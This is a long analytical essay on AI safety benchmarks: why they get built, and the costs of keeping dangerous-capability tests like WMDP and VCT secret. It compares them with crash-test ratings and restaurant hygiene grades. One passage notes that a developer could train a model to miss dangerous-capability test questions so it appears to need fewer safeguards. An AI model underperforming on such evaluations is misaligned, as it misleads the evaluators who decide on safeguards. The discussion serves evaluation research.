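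When safety benchmarks were rare, some people argued that building more of them would recruit researchers who don't otherwise work on safety. Many academics choose problems on which they can beat an accepted record, because that leads to publications. If they had a respected test of honesty, for example, they would compete to make models more honest, even without a particular interest in AI risk. This could work across borders too, since a researcher in China can compete on the same test as one in California without taking a position on AI policy.

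The argument also explains why such tests would be scarce. A builder has to turn a vague idea like honesty into something measurable, then persuade other people to use it. Since a few benchmarks get most of the citations, building one is risky for an academic who still needs a permanent job. Companies might avoid building tests that would make their models look bad, and governments may lack the expertise to build them.

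The prediction about recruitment has been fairly accurate. Researchers have published many papers on jailbreaks and defences, and shared tests such as AdvBench gave them a common way to claim progress. The general shortage has not lasted. Solanke found 57 new safety benchmarks in 2023 alone and concludes that the main problem is now fragmentation. The catalogue shows fewer new benchmarks in 2024 and 2025, but Röttger and colleagues, using different rules, found more in 2024 than in 2023, so it's unclear whether benchmark building has slowed.

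Solanke classed only seven of the 195 benchmarks as "Popular", a label for tests that have become a community standard or are heavily cited. Many of the rest are hard to compare. Three of them report a "safety score", for example, but one measures whether a model withholds forbidden information, another whether its answers are safe for a particular user, and the third whether it follows medical ethics. A developer looking for an accepted test has too many candidates and little guidance, which may be one reason so few of these benchmarks appear in launch reports.

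Repairing a jailbreak benchmark that researchers already use would probably do more good than building a new one. A funder could pay an engineer to maintain several such benchmarks, since academics get almost no credit for that work. The older argument for building new benchmarks still applies to dangers that have few good tests. According to Solanke, the best-known benchmarks mostly cover risks that were easy to measure or already familiar, while some of the most important risks from deployed models have only newer or more specialised benchmarks.

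## What is lost when a dangerous-capability test must stay secret

Researchers get citations for a benchmark mainly when other people use it, and nobody can use questions they can't see. Most of the questions in some dangerous-capability evaluations are secret, so researchers may get less credit for building one than for building an open test such as HarmBench. That would give academics another reason to build something else.

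### Two reasons for secrecy

Some test questions, or their answers, could help someone do harm. For example, a realistic test of whether a model can assist with a dangerous experiment may need an answer key that explains how to perform the experiment. This concern applies mostly to safety tests, because the answers to capability tests, such as solutions to mathematics problems, rarely help anyone do harm.

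Test builders also keep questions secret to prevent contamination, which can affect both safety tests and capability benchmarks. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of models' safety scores, uses private questions for this reason.

If a test is secret only to prevent contamination, its builder can publish the questions after retiring it, but a test that contains dangerous instructions is still dangerous to publish. Reviewers are also harder to choose for a dangerous-capability test. Almost any mathematician can check a secret mathematics problem, as long as it stays out of training data, but a person who asks to check a hazardous answer may be someone the secrecy is meant to stop.

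A developer that wanted to cheat on a mathematics benchmark would train its model to answer its questions correctly. On a test of dangerous skills, the developer would gain more by training the model to get the test's particular questions wrong, because a low score suggests that the model needs fewer safeguards.

### WMDP and the Virology Capabilities Test

Two well-known biology tests, WMDP and the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), have different publication policies. Two American non-profits, the Center for AI Safety and SecureBio, helped build both tests, and four of the VCT paper's nine authors had also worked on WMDP. The difference in policy therefore probably doesn't come from different attitudes to openness.

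*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes a test designed for any researcher to use. Academics and consultants wrote its 4,157 multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and computer security, at a cost of more than $200,000, or about $48 per question. The questions avoid the most dangerous knowledge and instead cover its precursors, its components and related topics, on the theory that a model that knows these will tend to know the dangerous material, and vice versa.

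The team screened the questions in these steps:

1. At least two experts from different organisations checked the quality of each question.
2. Experts flagged any question they considered sensitive, and the team removed it.
3. Two more experts checked each biology and chemistry question for sensitive information.
4. Outside lawyers helped the team check that publication complied with American export controls.

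The team held back 122 sensitive biology questions and used them to check whether the public ones were a good substitute. Two models got similar scores on the public and secret questions, both before and after the team tried to remove the models' hazardous knowledge. That supports using the public questions as a substitute, but the team tested only two models, and outsiders can't repeat the check.

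VCT measures practical skill. Each question describes a virology experiment and asks what went wrong or what to do next. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 virologists wrote more than 500 questions. Other experts reviewed and edited them without knowing who had written them, and SecureBio dropped any that non-experts could answer by searching the web. That left 322 questions, 221 of them with images. Virologists averaged only 22.1% on questions chosen to match their own specialities.

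SecureBio left out a small part of virology that it judged too hazardous, and says that all the techniques in the test are standard methods in everyday, beneficial research, but it still restricts access. Its FAQ for question writers, which doesn't name VCT but describes a matching project, suggests that contamination was a large part of the reason. SecureBio wrote that the test was "explicitly NOT meant as a training set" and that it would keep the underlying data away from developers. Training on the questions would make the scores unreliable and could also teach a model the skill that worries the testers.

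| | WMDP (2024) | VCT (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Knowledge related to biological, chemical and computer attacks | Solving practical problems in virology experiments |
| Questions in the first version | 4,157 | 322 |
| Removed as too sensitive | 122 biology questions, among others | A small part of virology |
| What the public can see | All the remaining questions, the code and a paper | A paper on the method, and models' scores |
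| Who can use the questions | Anyone | Organisations to which SecureBio grants access |

WMDP's openness made it less realistic. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, an analysis for Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) judged VCT substantially more informative than WMDP about real danger. They thought many WMDP questions resembled a science quiz. By then, leading models also had little room left to improve on WMDP, but they still had room on VCT.

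### What outsiders can do with an open test

Publishing a test's questions lets researchers develop remedies as well as measure danger. Li, Pan and colleagues released WMDP with a method for "unlearning", or removing selected knowledge from a trained model. The method cut one small model's score on the biology questions from 65.5% to 29.3%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, while its score on MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%.

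Other researchers could then try to do better on the same questions. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) still used them more than two and a half years later, comparing its new method with RMU, the method from the final version of the WMDP paper. Each such study gives WMDP's builders a citation. A research group without access to VCT can't run this kind of study on it.

Outsiders can also find mistakes in an open test. In April 2024 the WMDP team removed some biology questions that had too little to do with misuse, and thanked people at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, according to documentation reproduced by Ecosyste.ms. It also removed some computer security questions that were too long. The conference version of *The WMDP Benchmark* has 3,668 questions, 489 fewer than the first version, and anyone can compare the two sets.

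VCT has changed too. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), published in May, used its 101 text-only questions. By November, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) was using 107 text-only questions from a version with 279 questions in total, down from 322. There may have been excellent reasons for the change, but outsiders can't tell which questions SecureBio dropped or added, or how much of a difference between two scores comes from the new version.

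Errors in the answer key become more important as models improve. SecureBio noticed that AI models consistently disagreed with the experts' answers in a few cases, and acknowledged that experts may stop being a reliable standard. If 16 of the original 322 answers were wrong, a model that answered every question correctly would score 95%. Errors on that scale hardly matter when the best model scores 44%, as it did in 2025, but they would matter a great deal when comparing models that score 93% and 95%. If the test were public, any virologist could examine the disputed questions.

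### Whether secrecy costs the builder credit

The claim that secret tests bring their builders less credit rests more on argument than on measurement. Li, Pan and colleagues wrote that private tests limit research into reducing misuse, but they were making the case for their own open test and offered no data on citations or careers. None of the research on benchmark citations described earlier compares open dangerous-capability tests with secret ones. The closest result is that safety benchmarks with working public code had more citations than those with no public code, but a builder may not publish code for many reasons besides danger.

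Publication rules provide more direct evidence, but it is mixed. The NeurIPS rule that datasets must be public would presumably exclude a test like VCT. But ICML, another leading conference, accepted *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026), a biology test that is partly secret. *ABC-Bench* gives the instructions for two of its three tasks and withholds the third for safety reasons, but reports scores on all three. OpenAI and Anthropic had already used the test before releasing models.

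VCT's success is also evidence against a heavy penalty for secrecy. Ho and Berg found that developers reported it more often than any other biology tests except WMDP and an open test called LAB-Bench, which were also in the top three. Developers that run VCT name it in their reports, so its builders get credit even though most researchers can't use it. VCT has also attracted public money. SecureBio belongs to a consortium that won a three-year European Commission contract, and will build VCT into the Commission's system for assessing AI models.

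Controlling access to a test can even help its builder pay for the work, and so raise the builder's α. SecureBio asks some companies to cover the cost of assessing their models, which would be harder if those companies could download the questions and run the tests themselves.

### Why secrecy may cost FrontierMath less

FrontierMath and ARC-AGI, the mathematics and reasoning tests at the top of OpenAI's Astra announcement, also have private questions. Both are among the most prestigious benchmarks in AI, and OpenAI helped pay for FrontierMath, so secrecy alone can't explain why a test gets little credit. But the builders of these tests have some advantages that builders of dangerous-capability tests lack.

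Builders of capability benchmarks who keep their test questions private can still release realistic examples, with complete solutions, without helping anyone do harm. Other researchers can use the examples to develop new methods, then ask the builder to score those methods on the private questions. A virology test can also include harmless examples, but if the builder has removed everything sensitive, the examples may not represent the questions that matter most.

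Developers also want to publicise a high mathematics score, so each launch advertises the test as well as the model. They have less reason to publicise a high virology score, as the Astra launch showed.

The builder's reputation probably matters too, because people who can't inspect a test have to trust whoever built it. SecureBio already had virologists, contacts in government and experience with WMDP, none of which a PhD student with a secret test has. Secrecy may therefore do little harm to established organisations but much more to newcomers, though nobody seems to have tested this.

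### Publishing the method but not the questions

Publishing a test's items means releasing its questions and answers. Publishing its procedures means explaining who wrote the items, how experts checked them, how the builder scores answers and how it ran the models. Esposito and Zhang argue that these have opposite effects on a test's validity, which they describe with an equation that can be shortened to

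B(next year) = (1 − δ) · B(this year) + A.

Here B is the test's validity, δ is the share of it lost each year, and A is the validity that new and improved questions add. Developers can train on published questions, which raises δ. Publishing the test's procedures raises A, because critics can then hold the builder to account.

If δ and A stay constant, validity eventually settles at A/δ. Some invented numbers show how the choices compare:

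| What the builder publishes | δ | A | Validity in the long run |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Items and procedures | 50% | 6 | 12 |
| Nothing | 20% | 2 | 10 |
| Procedures only | 20% | 6 | 30 |

Publishing only the procedures gives clearly the best result here, but the model omits the corrections outsiders can make when they see the items, as they did with WMDP. If those corrections raise A to 8 and publication raises δ only to 25%, a fully open test settles at 32, slightly better than the 30 for procedures alone. The best policy for an ordinary benchmark therefore depends on how quickly AI models absorb published questions. For a hazardous test, the danger may rule out publishing the items regardless of the effect on validity.

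Ho and Berg's findings suggest that secret procedures damage a test's credibility more than secret items do. They could interpret VCT results because a public paper describes the test, but they had to take the results of most of the developers' own biology tests on trust because they knew so little about them. For example, Anthropic ran a trial of whether its model helped people plan to acquire a bioweapon, and set the threshold at five times the score of people with only the internet. Those people scored 25%, which implies a threshold of 125%, but Anthropic didn't say whether the scale went above 100%. Stating the scale's range would hardly help a terrorist, so Ho and Berg doubted that safety was the only reason for the missing details.

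*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes 28 criteria for what developers should disclose about chemical and biological tests, including the number of questions, how the test's builder checked the answers, and which safeguards were active during testing. A developer that changes the scoring of an outside organisation's test should say so and explain why, which would also protect the organisation from blame for the developer's changes.

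The standard asks for at least one sample question and answer, but lets developers black out the dangerous parts. The team's example replaces the pathogen's name and about 1,000 words of instructions with labels, but still shows what kind of answer the test requires. The team also states that the question is about average in difficulty for the test. If a developer must omit other details, it can show them to an independent organisation, such as a government institute, and publish that organisation's statement about them.

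When builders of a secret test publish their procedures, other researchers can copy and cite the method, which can give the builders the credit they deserve for a good design. But readers still can't tell from the procedures whether the individual questions are good. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that a report could meet their standard even if the test it describes is badly flawed.

### Letting reviewers see the questions

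Someone has to read a test's questions to find the bad ones, but builders of secret tests often publish very few. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) made two paired examples public and restricted access to the full set of 107 evaluations, which it describes as accepted practice in biosecurity research.

Suppose 11 of those 107 evaluations had serious flaws. A reviewer who read two at random would have a 20% chance of seeing at least one flawed evaluation, and a reviewer who read 30 would have a 98% chance. The selection has to be random because builders naturally choose good examples to publish. A reviewer can therefore learn a lot about a test's quality from only part of it, and a leak of that part would do less damage than a leak of the whole test.

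*BioDisclose* (2026), a test of whether models reveal dangerous medical and biological information, sets out typical terms for this kind of access. Applicants must state their purpose, their institution and how they will protect the material. They can't pass it on or use it to make models more capable, and may receive only the part they need. These terms allow replication, but a researcher without an institution may not qualify, and the builder can choose to refuse.

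A builder could use that discretion to choose friendly reviewers. A conference or government institute could choose them instead, as journals choose referees, but the risk of a leak would still grow with the number of reviewers. If each had a 1% chance of leaking the questions, the overall risk would be about 10% with ten reviewers and 63% with 100. Controlled access can therefore let a few people check a test, but it can't safely give a test as many users as WMDP has.

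Some specialists are too cautious to share their tests even with one another. NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, set up a working group on biology evaluations (NTI, 2026). Members compare definitions and published theories of how AI could contribute to an attack, but the rules forbid them to request or exchange benchmark content, evaluation data or code. They can therefore agree on what a good test should measure but may not learn whether another member's test measures it.

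### Publishing scores on hidden questions

A test's builder can also run every important model itself and publish the scores. SecureBio does this on a public dashboard that covers VCT, ABC-Bench and other tests. The dashboard includes models from nine companies over more than three years, all tested the same way. Outsiders can therefore compare companies, which developers' own private tests rarely allow.

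Public scores make a test well known and give journalists and officials a reason to cite it, but readers still have to trust the test's builder, who has to keep paying to test new models. SecureBio gives developers only overall scores so that they can't tune their models to particular questions, but this also prevents developers from pointing out which questions seem wrong.

SecureBio checks for leaks by keeping some questions entirely to itself and watching for models that do better on the questions it has shared. The method resembles the WMDP team's use of its 122 secret questions, but it works poorly on small tests. Suppose a test developer shares 200 questions and holds back 50. A model whose true accuracy is 50% on both sets could easily score ten percentage points higher on one of them by luck, so only a gap of about 16 points or more would be strong evidence of a leak. Expert-written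 questions are expensive, which makes it hard to hold back enough for a more sensitive check.

The organisation that runs a dashboard also gets most of the prestige from it. SecureBio told its question writers that it would pay them and could thank them by name in the paper, but would consider co-authorship only for people who contributed extensively beyond writing and reviewing questions. A virologist who wrote some of the best questions in the test may be unable to show them to a hiring committee.

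## How consumer ratings turned safety into a selling point

SecureBio's dashboard lets outsiders compare AI companies on the same tests. American car buyers got a similar comparison in 1979, when the government published its first crash-test results. In MPR's *Jack Gillis shares tips on buying a car* (1995), Gillis, who wrote the consumer guide *The Car Book*, said that almost every car advertisement now mentioned safety, a word unheard of in advertising a few years earlier. He credited crash tests and similar ratings with giving the makers of safer cars a "marketing tool".

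If Gillis was right, published ratings could also make safety profitable in other industries. To test Gillis's claim, we need to know whether ratings changed what people bought, how carmakers designed their cars, and how many people died in real crashes.

### How a crash-test rating works

An organisation that doesn't make cars obtains one, crashes it in the same way as every other car it tests, and publishes a simple score. The side-impact test of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American non-profit, is a good example. Liu, Ranjan and Shiller (2020), in *Are Coarse Ratings Fine?*, describe the procedure:

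1. A barrier weighing 1,500 kg hits the side of the stationary car at 50 km/h.
2. Engineers measure how close the pillar between the doors has come to the middle of the driver's seat. Instruments in a dummy record the forces on its head, neck, torso and pelvis.
3. The car's structure and each of the four body regions get a grade of good, acceptable, marginal or poor. A body region gets the grade of its worst measurement.
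4. IIHS converts the five grades into demerits, which determine the overall rating.

IIHS also gives a Top Safety Pick award to cars that do well enough across several tests, and it changes the criteria most years. A buyer can look for the award without knowing how the tests work.

IIHS rates some models without crashing them, either by verifying the manufacturer's own test data or by applying the rating of another car with the same structure (Schumacher, Teoh and Nolan, 2026, *Lives saved through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's crashworthiness ratings program*).

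Frontal test results are comparable only between cars of similar weight, because each test imitates a collision with a car of the same weight. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, also pointed out that testers crashed only one car of each model because of the cost. Nobody could therefore be sure how much a second test would have changed the score.

### Who pays for the tests

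Crash-test results are a public good, so it's hard to charge the people who benefit from them. Three major programmes found other sources of money:

| Programme | First ratings or results | Who paid | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Car Assessment Program (NCAP), US | 1979 | The US government | One to five stars since 1993 |
| IIHS ratings, US | 1995 | Car insurers | Good, acceptable, marginal or poor |
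| Euro NCAP | 1997 | At first, three European governments and a motoring federation | Up to four stars at first, later five |

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, a federal agency, ran the first programme. Each year it drove about 37 new models into a fixed barrier at 35 miles per hour. The agency said its goal was to raise public awareness, not to set a safety standard. According to a first-person account published by NRSPP, an Australian road safety programme, Japanese carmakers came to the first big press conference with statements about how they were improving their cars.

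Three insurance associations that together represented 80% of the American car insurance market founded IIHS in 1959 (Duong and Scott, 2025, *Do Weight-Neutral Safety Ratings Curb the Vehicle Arms Race?*). Insurers gain from safer cars because they pay for injuries. *Crash test dummies*, a study of televised IIHS tests, found that injury claims closely tracked crash-test ratings among cars of the same class.

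Joint funding also reduces free-riding. Suppose a year of testing costs $20 million and saves insurers $100 million in claims. An insurer with 10% of the market would save $10 million, so it wouldn't pay for the tests on its own. Insurers with 80% of the market would together save $80 million, four times the cost. Competition may later force insurers to pass on some of the savings as lower premiums, but by 2026 insurers had contributed $600 million to IIHS and its sister organisation.

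The British, Swedish and Dutch governments and the FIA, an international motoring federation, backed Euro NCAP. According to Newcarnet, European carmakers did their own crash tests before Euro NCAP but didn't publish the results, so the unravelling that theory predicts had not happened. Even if they had published them, buyers couldn't have compared the results because carmakers didn't use a standard test.

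### The Rover 100

Euro NCAP published its first results, for seven small cars, on 4 February 1997. Global NCAP's *Euro NCAP Marks 20th Anniversary Of Life-Saving Crash Tests* lists the scores for protecting adult occupants. The Ford Fiesta and Volkswagen Polo got three stars out of four. The Fiat Punto, Nissan Micra, Vauxhall Corsa and Renault Clio got two, and the Rover 100, a top seller, got one.

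In the Rover, the dummy's head missed the airbag and hit the front pillar. What Car?'s *The history of Euro NCAP crash tests* reports that the results put off so many buyers that Rover withdrew the car soon afterwards. According to Evo's *Euro NCAP turns 20*, sales "tanked" and Rover stopped selling it six months after the results came out.

The timing suggests that the rating hurt sales, but the Rover 100 was also an updated version of the Metro, which went on sale in 1980, and all six of its rivals in the test had newer designs. Its sales might have declined soon even without the rating. The four cars with two stars stayed on the market, which could mean that buyers punished only the worst score, or that they preferred newer cars.

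A better test would compare the Rover's monthly sales with those of other ageing small cars that Euro NCAP hadn't tested. If they all declined at the same rate, the rating probably had little effect. If the Rover's sales fell much faster than the others' after February 1997, the rating would be the most likely cause.

The car's age and its bad rating may also have combined to end its production. Suppose that making the car much safer would have cost £200 million, and that Rover expected to sell another 100,000 cars at a profit of £500 each. The improvement would have protected only £50 million of profit. A company that expected to sell a million of a new model at the same profit per car would have had £500 million to protect, so a bad rating could have given it good reason to pay for a redesign instead of ending production.

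### How carmakers responded

Carmakers attacked Euro NCAP's first tests as unfair and claimed that no car could get four stars. According to The AA's *AA celebrates 20 years of Euro NCAP* (2017), they argued that cars would have to be built like battering rams to pass. Volvo's S40 got four stars five months later.

Five months is too short to develop a new car, so the S40 mostly shows that carmakers already knew how to do better. Later events are stronger evidence that they responded to the ratings. The European Commission describes a steady stream of four-star cars from July 1997 and a first five-star car, the Renault Laguna, in 2001. The Renault Modus got five stars in 2004, after some people had suggested that they were out of reach for a small car.

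Better technology and stricter laws could explain part of that progress. The effect of ratings is easier to isolate when a tester introduces a new crash test and carmakers quickly improve on it. In 2012, IIHS began testing crashes in which only the front corner of a car, 25% of its width, hits an obstacle. The average score that year was about 2 on a scale from 1 (poor) to 4 (good). By 2016, 13 manufacturers had changed the structure of 97 models, according to IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016), and nearly three quarters of those models then got a good rating.

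Liu and colleagues found another sign that carmakers designed for ratings. They examined the four side-impact measurements on which cars had the most room to improve in 2005. On two of them, including the position of the pillar between the doors, many cars scored just well enough to get a better grade. By 2015, cars were clustering near the threshold for the best grade. Carmakers that cared only about reducing injuries would have little reason to stop at those points.

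Most of these improvements needed a major redesign. Liu and colleagues calculated that a model without an award had about a 3% chance of earning one in a year when its maker left the design mostly unchanged, and a 14% chance in a year with a major redesign. This fits the explanation that Rover had little reason to improve a car near the end of its life.

Ratings can also push carmakers to exceed legal requirements. A car that just met the updated federal roof-strength standard would have rated near the bottom of IIHS's marginal range, two grades below good. In Latin America, where safety laws are generally weak, the Chevrolet Onix went from zero to five stars in less than a decade, according to *The US Invented Life-Saving Car Safety Ratings. Now They're Useless*.

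### Whether ratings changed sales

Carmakers would have responded even if they only believed that ratings affected sales, but the belief seems well founded. *Subaru, Volvo dealers report sales boost from good crash test ratings* (IIHS, 2013) describes a survey of dealers after IIHS published its first results for the new corner test. Volvo dealers reported selling 41% more S60s, which had a good rating, the week after the announcement than the week before. Subaru dealers reported a 14% increase for the Forester, also rated good, while sales of the poorly rated Jeep Patriot fell 2%.

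These figures depend on what dealers remembered or chose to report, and sales can change a lot from week to week. IIHS also had an interest in finding that its ratings mattered. The surveys don't show whether the increase lasted.

Duong and Scott did a much stronger study, using registrations of new cars in Texas from 2014 to 2019. They relied on the fact that IIHS changes its award criteria most years, so a car can lose its award without becoming any less safe. For the 2018 award, for example, IIHS added a minimum rating of "acceptable" on one of eight tests. Simply comparing the sales of cars with and without an award would be misleading, because safer cars may also be better in other ways.

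Duong and Scott compared cars with and without an award that had the same results on the individual tests. The award raised demand by about 11%, enough to take a typical model from 0.6% of the market to about 0.67%. As a check, they tried the criteria from earlier years, which shouldn't have affected current sales, and found no meaningful effect.

The 11% includes the effect of advertising, because carmakers and dealers promote models that win awards. It is therefore a good measure of the award's value to a carmaker, but not of how much buyers care about safety for its own sake.

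*Crash test dummies* found that showing IIHS crash tests on NBC's television news programme *Dateline* affected neither market shares nor carmakers' share prices. It suggests that this may be partly because of how the programme presented the tests. Liu and colleagues found that buyers responded to the Top Safety Pick award but apparently not to the separate test ratings behind it, so a simple label may influence buyers more than dramatic crash footage does.

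Buyers also care about things other than safety. In NHTSA and Kelley Blue Book's *New Government 5-Star Safety Ratings* (2009), a survey that included 774 likely buyers, 56% said that safety ratings strongly influenced their final choice, but the ratings weren't the main factor for most of them. An 11% increase in demand is consistent with this, since it would be valuable to a carmaker but too small to make an unpopular car sell well.

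### The untested passenger side

When IIHS introduced its corner test, it crashed only the driver's side, because cars always have a driver on the road but often have no front passenger. It later ran the same test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs with good driver-side ratings. *Comparison of vehicle structure and occupant responses* (Mueller and Nolan, 2016) reported that one would have earned a good rating, three acceptable, two marginal and one poor.

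The 2015 Toyota RAV4 did worst. The crash pushed its structure up to 13 inches further into the passenger's space than the earlier test had pushed it into the driver's, and the door came open. Toyota had visibly strengthened only the driver's side, but some cars that looked the same on both sides also protected the passenger less well than the driver.

IIHS also crashed the passenger's side of the RAV4 and the Honda CR-V in its older frontal test, in which 40% of the car's width hits the barrier. Both would have got a good rating. Countries that drive on the left run a similar test on what is the passenger's side in America, so carmakers had a reason to protect both sides. No other organisation did the corner test, so nobody was testing the passenger's side in that kind of crash, and the RAV4 was weak there.

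IIHS contributed to the gap. David Zuby, its chief research officer, said it had encouraged carmakers to start with the driver's side if that allowed them to improve more models quickly. Protecting drivers first may have been sensible, but more than 1,600 front-seat passengers died in frontal crashes in 2014, according to IIHS.

IIHS considered choosing at random which side of a car to test, as it did in its roof test, according to Mays's *Driver, Passenger May Not Get Same Crash Protection*. A carmaker that strengthened only one side would then have had a 50% chance of a bad result. In 2017, IIHS instead added a separate test for the passenger's side. Cars rated on it that year averaged 2.3 out of 4, compared with 3.4 on the driver's side. Safe Home Alabama's *Good Ratings for Five Small SUVs in Passenger-Side Small Overlap Crash Test* reports that five of seven small SUVs got a good rating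 in a later round.

A crash test can also be set at the wrong speed. *A Market Systems Analysis of the U.S. Sport Utility Vehicle Market* notes that carmakers have an incentive to design for the government's 35-mile-per-hour frontal test, although about 98% of frontal crashes in America are slower. It cites an earlier simulation suggesting that designing cars for a slower test could reduce serious injuries.

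### Whether higher-rated cars injured fewer people

A car built to do well in a test is safer only if the test resembles real crashes. IIHS researchers compared test ratings with deaths in several studies, which Schumacher and colleagues summarise:

| IIHS test | Comparison | Driver deaths in cars rated good, compared with poor |
|---|---|---|
| 40% frontal overlap | Head-on crashes between two cars of the same type | Odds 74% lower |
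| 40% frontal overlap | All crashes between two cars of the same type | Odds 34% lower, but possibly no difference |
| Side impact | Side crashes | Risk 70% lower |
| 25% frontal overlap, driver's side | Frontal crashes | Risk 12% lower |

One advantage of the head-on comparison is that both cars are in the same collision, so if one driver was speeding, that affects the force on both. But the sample was small, and the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 91%.

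Cautious people may also be more likely to buy highly rated cars, which would make the ratings look more accurate than they are. Liu and colleagues separated the effect of the car from the effect of the driver by comparing cars just on either side of a test's threshold. Suppose one car measures 12.4 cm and another 12.5 cm, and only the first qualifies for an award. The two cars protect people almost equally well, so if drivers of the first die much less often, the likely reason is that they drive more carefully.

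Among recent models, cars with an award had a raw death rate of 7.88 per million cars per quarter, 21% lower than the 9.95 for cars without one. After allowing for the test measurements, Liu and colleagues estimated that driving habits alone made drivers of cars with an award about 22% less likely to die. Differences between drivers could therefore account for most or all of the raw gap.

Cars with better test measurements still had fewer driver deaths, and once Liu and colleagues allowed for those measurements, they found no evidence that newer designs were safer than older ones. Most of the progress in protecting drivers seems to have come in the areas that IIHS tested. The award was a much poorer guide than the measurements because it reduced dozens of numbers to a yes or no.

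Schumacher and colleagues went further and estimated how many lives the ratings saved. Let F be the number of deaths in a year, E the reduction in the death rate for cars rated good, G the share of cars with a good rating that year, and G₀ the share when the test began. Then

lives saved = F · E · (G − G₀) / (1 − E · G).

Suppose 1,000 people died, a good rating halves the risk of death, and the share of cars rated good rose from 20% to 80%. The formula gives 1,000 × 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.6 = 500 deaths avoided, so 1,500 people would have died if cars hadn't improved.

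Adding up the results for each test and year from 1999 to 2024 gives 48,352 lives saved. Schumacher and colleagues value those lives at $538 billion, almost 900 times what insurers contributed. They work for IIHS, so they were judging their own employer's programme. They also didn't adjust for drivers' age and sex or for the weight of the cars.

The bigger problem is that the formula credits IIHS with the whole increase in good ratings. The team tried to exclude the effect of new legal requirements by limiting the analysis to cars with certain features, such as side airbags, but carmakers would presumably have made some of the other improvements anyway. In its study of lives saved by safety technology, NHTSA mostly avoided crediting test programmes because so many other improvements happened at the same time.

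The ratio of 900 to one also leaves out what carmakers spent on stronger cars. Americans bought roughly 400 million new cars and light trucks in those years. If the improvements added $100 to the cost of each, they would have cost about $40 billion in total, and the ratio would fall to about 13 to one. That would still be an excellent return, and the ratio would be more than six to one even if half the lives would have been saved without ratings.

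### Restaurant hygiene grades

Car ratings might have worked for reasons peculiar to cars, so restaurant hygiene grades are a useful second case. In November 1997, a Los Angeles television station showed hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. The county already inspected restaurants, and in January 1998 it began giving each one a grade card after an inspection. Many cities in the county soon required restaurants to display the card in the window.

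In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), Jin and Leslie found that hygiene grade cards raised restaurants' inspection scores by about 5%. Before the cards, changes in hygiene had been unrelated to a restaurant's revenue, but with them, restaurants with an A earned about 5% more revenue than those with a B. Scores might have risen because inspectors became more generous, so Jin and Leslie also looked at hospital records and estimated that the cards reduced admissions for food-related illness by 20%.

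That last result became influential. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, found that officials or commentators had cited it in 61% of the debates they identified about adopting such grades. But when they collected data for more years, they found that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history had hit the south of the state just before the period Jin and Leslie studied. The main source seems to have been a single egg producer.

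As the outbreak ended, illness fell across southern California, including in places without grade cards. Neighbouring Orange County, which didn't grade restaurants, makes a useful comparison:

| Salmonella cases per 100,000 people | 1994 | 1997 | 1998 | Change from 1997 to 1998 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Los Angeles County | 25.2 | 20.0 | 16.1 | −20% |
| Orange County | 24.8 | 20.3 | 12.0 | −41% |

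The fall was larger in Orange County than in Los Angeles, which we wouldn't expect if the cards had caused the fall in Los Angeles. Ho and colleagues also applied Jin and Leslie's statistical model to the rest of southern California, as if those counties had introduced cards in 1998, and found an "effect" of about the same size.

*New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading: Reply* (Jin and Leslie, 2019) agrees that the decline in foodborne illness in Los Angeles wasn't significantly different from the decline in the rest of southern California, and suggests that the grade cards might have improved hygiene in other counties too. *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness* (Handan-Nader and Ho, 2019) replies that southern California covers more than 55,000 square miles and that the decline began after 1994, years before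 the first card. It adds that inspectors needed months to reach more than 20,000 restaurants, so any effect should have appeared gradually and in Los Angeles first.

The outbreak is the better explanation, but grade cards may still affect health. A few outbreaks cause most of the hospital admissions, so smaller changes are hard to see. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader acknowledged in *The False Promise of Simple Information Disclosure* that better statistical designs couldn't reliably detect even a substantial effect. A later study linked New York's letter grades to fewer salmonella infections, according to Food Safety News' *Letter grades for restaurants helped reduce salmonella illnesses in New York City* (2018).

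The findings on inspection scores and revenue, which Ho and colleagues didn't re-examine, suggest that restaurants and customers responded to the cards, as carmakers and car buyers did to crash tests. But higher grades don't always mean cleaner kitchens. The Transparency Policy Project describes research by Ho that found grade inflation in San Diego and inconsistent scoring by inspectors in New York.

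### When ratings work

A rating has to predict real harm, or companies will spend money on better scores without making anyone safer. Crash tests predicted harm reasonably well because the forces on a dummy in a laboratory are much the same as those on a driver in a road crash. The link between a restaurant's grade and its customers' health is weaker, because an inspector may see a dirty floor but not the salmonella inside an egg.

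Scores also have to be comparable, and they stop being useful when almost everyone does well. The Consumer Federation of America's *Celebrating the 40th Anniversary of NHTSA's New Car Assessment Program* (2019) criticized "starflation" in the government's ratings. IIHS dropped its roof test in 2022 because nearly every car got a good rating, and it has made other tests harder. A simple score can still be badly designed. Liu and colleagues estimated that giving the same number of awards, but to the cars with the lowest predicted death rates, would reduce driver deaths by 3.8%.

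People need to see the score when they are deciding what to buy. *Digitizing Disclosure* found that showing San Francisco restaurants' hygiene scores on the review site Yelp reduced people's intention to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12% relative to the others. A prominent warning on the worst restaurants reduced it by a further 9%. The city had already scored these restaurants, so the difference came from where customers saw the information.

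The money for safety testing should come from someone who doesn't sell the product and has a lasting reason to pay. Governments meet the first requirement but not always the second. The US government published the first *Car Book* in 1980. Most cars failed, and hundreds of thousands of Americans asked for a copy. The Reagan administration then cancelled it, even though Gillis had proposed charging $2 a copy to cover the cost. Insurers have a steadier interest in crash tests because they pay for injuries whichever party is in power.

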